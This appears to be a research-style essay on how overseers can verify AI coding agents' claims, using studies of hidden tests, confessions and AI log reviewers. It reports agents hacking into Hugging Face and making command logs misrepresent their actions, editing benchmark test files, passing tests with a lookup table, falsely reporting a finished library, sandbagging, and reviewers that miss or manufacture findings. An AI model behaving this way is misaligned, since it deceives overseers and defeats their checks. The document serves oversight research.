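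Tests that agents write for themselves are weak evidence that their work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that coding agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, although passing barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

An agent that chooses which results to show can leave out the unfavorable ones. If a faulty program passes an unreliable test 20% of the time, an agent that runs the test five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to show the overseer. The overseer would see the failures in a log of all five runs.

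However, the agent must not be able to tamper with the log. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents developed ways to make a record of commands show different actions from the ones they had taken.

Tests need the same protection. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI, found in 2025 that several models had edited the test files on a coding benchmark. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the original files before grading.

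### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Protecting the tests does not stop an agent from fitting its work to them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data-reading program (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

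All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with the coding tool Claude Code. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

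Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, a term for scoring well without doing the intended task. Kezendirane objects that this mixes exploits with ordinary failures. An unfinished program without exploits can also do worse on harder tests, as the real compiler did.

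Whatever the cause, the visible scores no longer separated good programs from bad ones, so discounting the scores by any factor could not have identified the lookup table.

When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see additional, harder tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

### A test score for the wrong thing

An agent can also pass a sound test with work that differs from what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can reuse. The researchers' 222 tests compared the rebuilt table's behavior with the original's. Because a library does nothing visible by itself, the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed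 to use it.

In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which passed, but not read the test code. One of these agents never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. The libraries from the other 11 runs passed 221 or 222.

In seven of those 11 runs, however, the demonstration page used its own code for some features, such as sorting or resizing columns, while the library's version was missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing function. In a run where the page did use the library, disabling the same function made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

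One agent reported a finished library with sorting, selection and resizing, but had written a single 1,758-line file with no library. Its near-perfect score was accurate for the demonstration page, which was not what the user had asked for. This evidence comes from 18 runs of one task, so it does not show how common the problem is.

### Mistakes the agent has not noticed

Hidden tests can also find mistakes that an agent would never report because it hasn't detected them. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agents did not see the results. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 67% of the chains.

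After one unnoticed mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling. This was partly because harder requests tended to follow mistakes. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 points more often on an agent's faulty code than on the original developers' code.

The researchers then told agents when a request had failed the hidden tests, without saying why, and gave them one chance to repair it. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average. Mistakes that an agent had repaired no longer hurt later requests. For two models tested further, naming the failing test once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that the request had failed.

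Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but wrongly rejecting half of them canceled most of the gain. Unlike a rejection, a discount factor gives the agent no chance to repair its work, because it changes only what the overseer believes.

### Training models to confess

Hidden tests are expensive, so it would help overseers if agents volunteered their failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized in training for admitting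 a fault.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if a quarter of the answers broke an instruction, the model would have failed to confess about 18% of its violations.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, which often fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

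In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because a model that has cheated can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts a lie half the time and an honest confession more often, the model earns more reward on average by confessing honestly.

Their follow-up compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved, and changed little when it had not. Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it did so to avoid the consequences of a high score.

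OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was mostly because of confusion, not deceit. Confessions are therefore best suited to faults the agent knows about, such as a deleted test or an unopened file, and would probably reveal few of the unnoticed mistakes in Cuadron and Gupta's chains. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem its overseers didn't think to ask about.

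### AI reviewers of agents' logs

Agents produce more logs than people can read. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered about 1,300 transcripts, so its staff had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's warning that one of these models often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

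METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 agent logs for testing such reviewers. People had checked 2,690 of the logs, and on these the best AI reviewers had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless logs, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% error rate on harmless logs, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

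OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on that study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on how common misbehavior is. If a reviewer catches 98% of bad logs and flags 5% of harmless ones, it arises when about 3% of logs are bad. At 1.8%, the rate of severe overselling that Transluce found in SWE-chat, the same reviewer would produce about 176 real catches and 491 false alarms in 10,000 logs. Most of the flags would be false, but a person would have to read only 667 logs instead of 10,000.

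Real misbehavior may be harder to catch than the examples in METR's collection. METR warns that few of them occurred naturally, and that the sabotage it produced by instructing models is often obvious. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not yet suitable where an overseer has to catch nearly every case.

AI reviewers are much worse at judging whether finished code is correct than at detecting cheating. Cuadron and Gupta showed ten models equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the models judged them correctly 53% of the time. Lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, and strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. One likely reason is that cheating usually leaves a visible action in the log, whereas a mistake that one model overlooked may be just as hard for another to see.

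Kezendirane tested whether reviewers could tell cheating from honest failure. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could raise its visible score by dropping orders from its list or marking them complete without evidence.

| Reviewer | Cheating runs caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Same model, second prompt | 4 | 0 |
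| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

The fixed rules did best, but they covered only these two tricks. Kezendirane also scripted 30 runs with a third trick, in which the agent added irrelevant orders and completed them to raise the share of orders it had completed. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it. An overseer could therefore use fixed rules for known tricks and, for new ones, read the model's descriptions as well as its verdicts.

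A reviewer's verdict is also a report, and training can bias it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an AI auditor for concerning findings, and it learned to manufacture them. Rosu and Wang had to include harmless cases in training to keep false alarms low.

### What a check is worth

An overseer can also use corrected reports to decide where to ask for proof. Suppose accepting a success is worth 1, accepting a failure is worth −3, and rejecting either is worth 0. If the corrected chance of success is p, accepting the work without a check is worth p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A perfect check lets the overseer accept every success and reject every failure, which is worth p on average before subtracting the resources used for checking.

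| Corrected chance of success | Best choice without a check | Value of that choice | Value with a perfect check | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reject | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | Reject | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | Either | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 85% | Accept | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 95% | Accept | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

If work has a 60% chance of being good, the overseer would reject it without a check, so checking lets the overseer accept the work when it is good. At 95%, the overseer would accept the work anyway, and a check prevents them from occasionally accepting bad work. If a check lowers the payoff by 0.3, it is worthwhile when the chance that the work is good is between 30% and 90%.

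Suppose 100 reports have corrected values of 95% (40 reports), 60% (40 reports) and 20% (20 reports). An overseer who relies on the corrected values alone accepts the best 40 reports and rejects the rest, which is worth 32. Checking all 100 is worth 36. Accepting the best 40, checking the middle 40 and rejecting the last 20 is worth 44.

The combined policy depends on an accurate correction. If the best group actually succeeds only 70% of the time, the policy is worth 4, while checking everything is worth 26.

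The random audits of accepted work suggested earlier would reveal such an error over time. Auditing a tenth of those 40 reports costs 1.2, and at a success rate of 95% the four checks prevent losses of 0.6 on average, so the net cost is only 0.6 per 100 reports. The overseer should also check some of the rejected work, since any improvement in the model would otherwise go unnoticed.

Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification helps explain which claims to check. In the model, a borrower knows how a project turned out, but a lender can find out only by paying for an investigation. The lender accepts full repayment without questions and investigates when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, because the borrower could gain by making that claim falsely. An agent seeking approval could similarly gain by falsely claiming success. Townsend also showed that investigating a random selection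 of such claims can be cheaper than investigating all of them.

Gans and Holden extend this reasoning to AI agents that can hide what they did. Rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives and the agent can't learn in advance which tasks the overseer will audit. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to reduce what the agent gains from misconduct or make concealment harder.

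An imperfect check is worth less. At a 75% chance of success, its value is 0.75 times the difference between the share of correct work it accepts and the share of wrong work it accepts. For the AI code reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test, that difference was at most 0.15, so a review was worth at most about 0.11. At a 60% chance of success, a review was worth nothing, because work that passed was still too likely to be wrong.

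### The case against relying on proof alone

Getting proof takes a lot of work, and few users will write hidden tests for every request. Repairs also took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, and the share of chains in which something that had worked later broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

A demand for one kind of proof can also make agents neglect other parts of the work. In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each of the three runs without access to the official tests. It wrote none in the six runs with access, even when the library was genuine. It also stopped including the packaging file that other programmers would need to install the library.

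Agents may also get better at producing whatever evidence satisfies the overseer. In OpenAI's experiment, for example, the model learned to supply false word counts, which were the sign its judge looked for. Gans and Holden show that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden, so a drop in detected problems may partly reflect better concealment.

Finally, some work can't be tested before the overseer has to decide. An agent may recommend a research direction, a design for a large system or a price for a new product, and nobody will know for months whether it was right. The agent can't prove its claim, so the overseer can't infer anything from the lack of proof. Correcting the claim for known bias can still help, because it requires only the outcomes of earlier recommendations, which the overseer can record as they become known.
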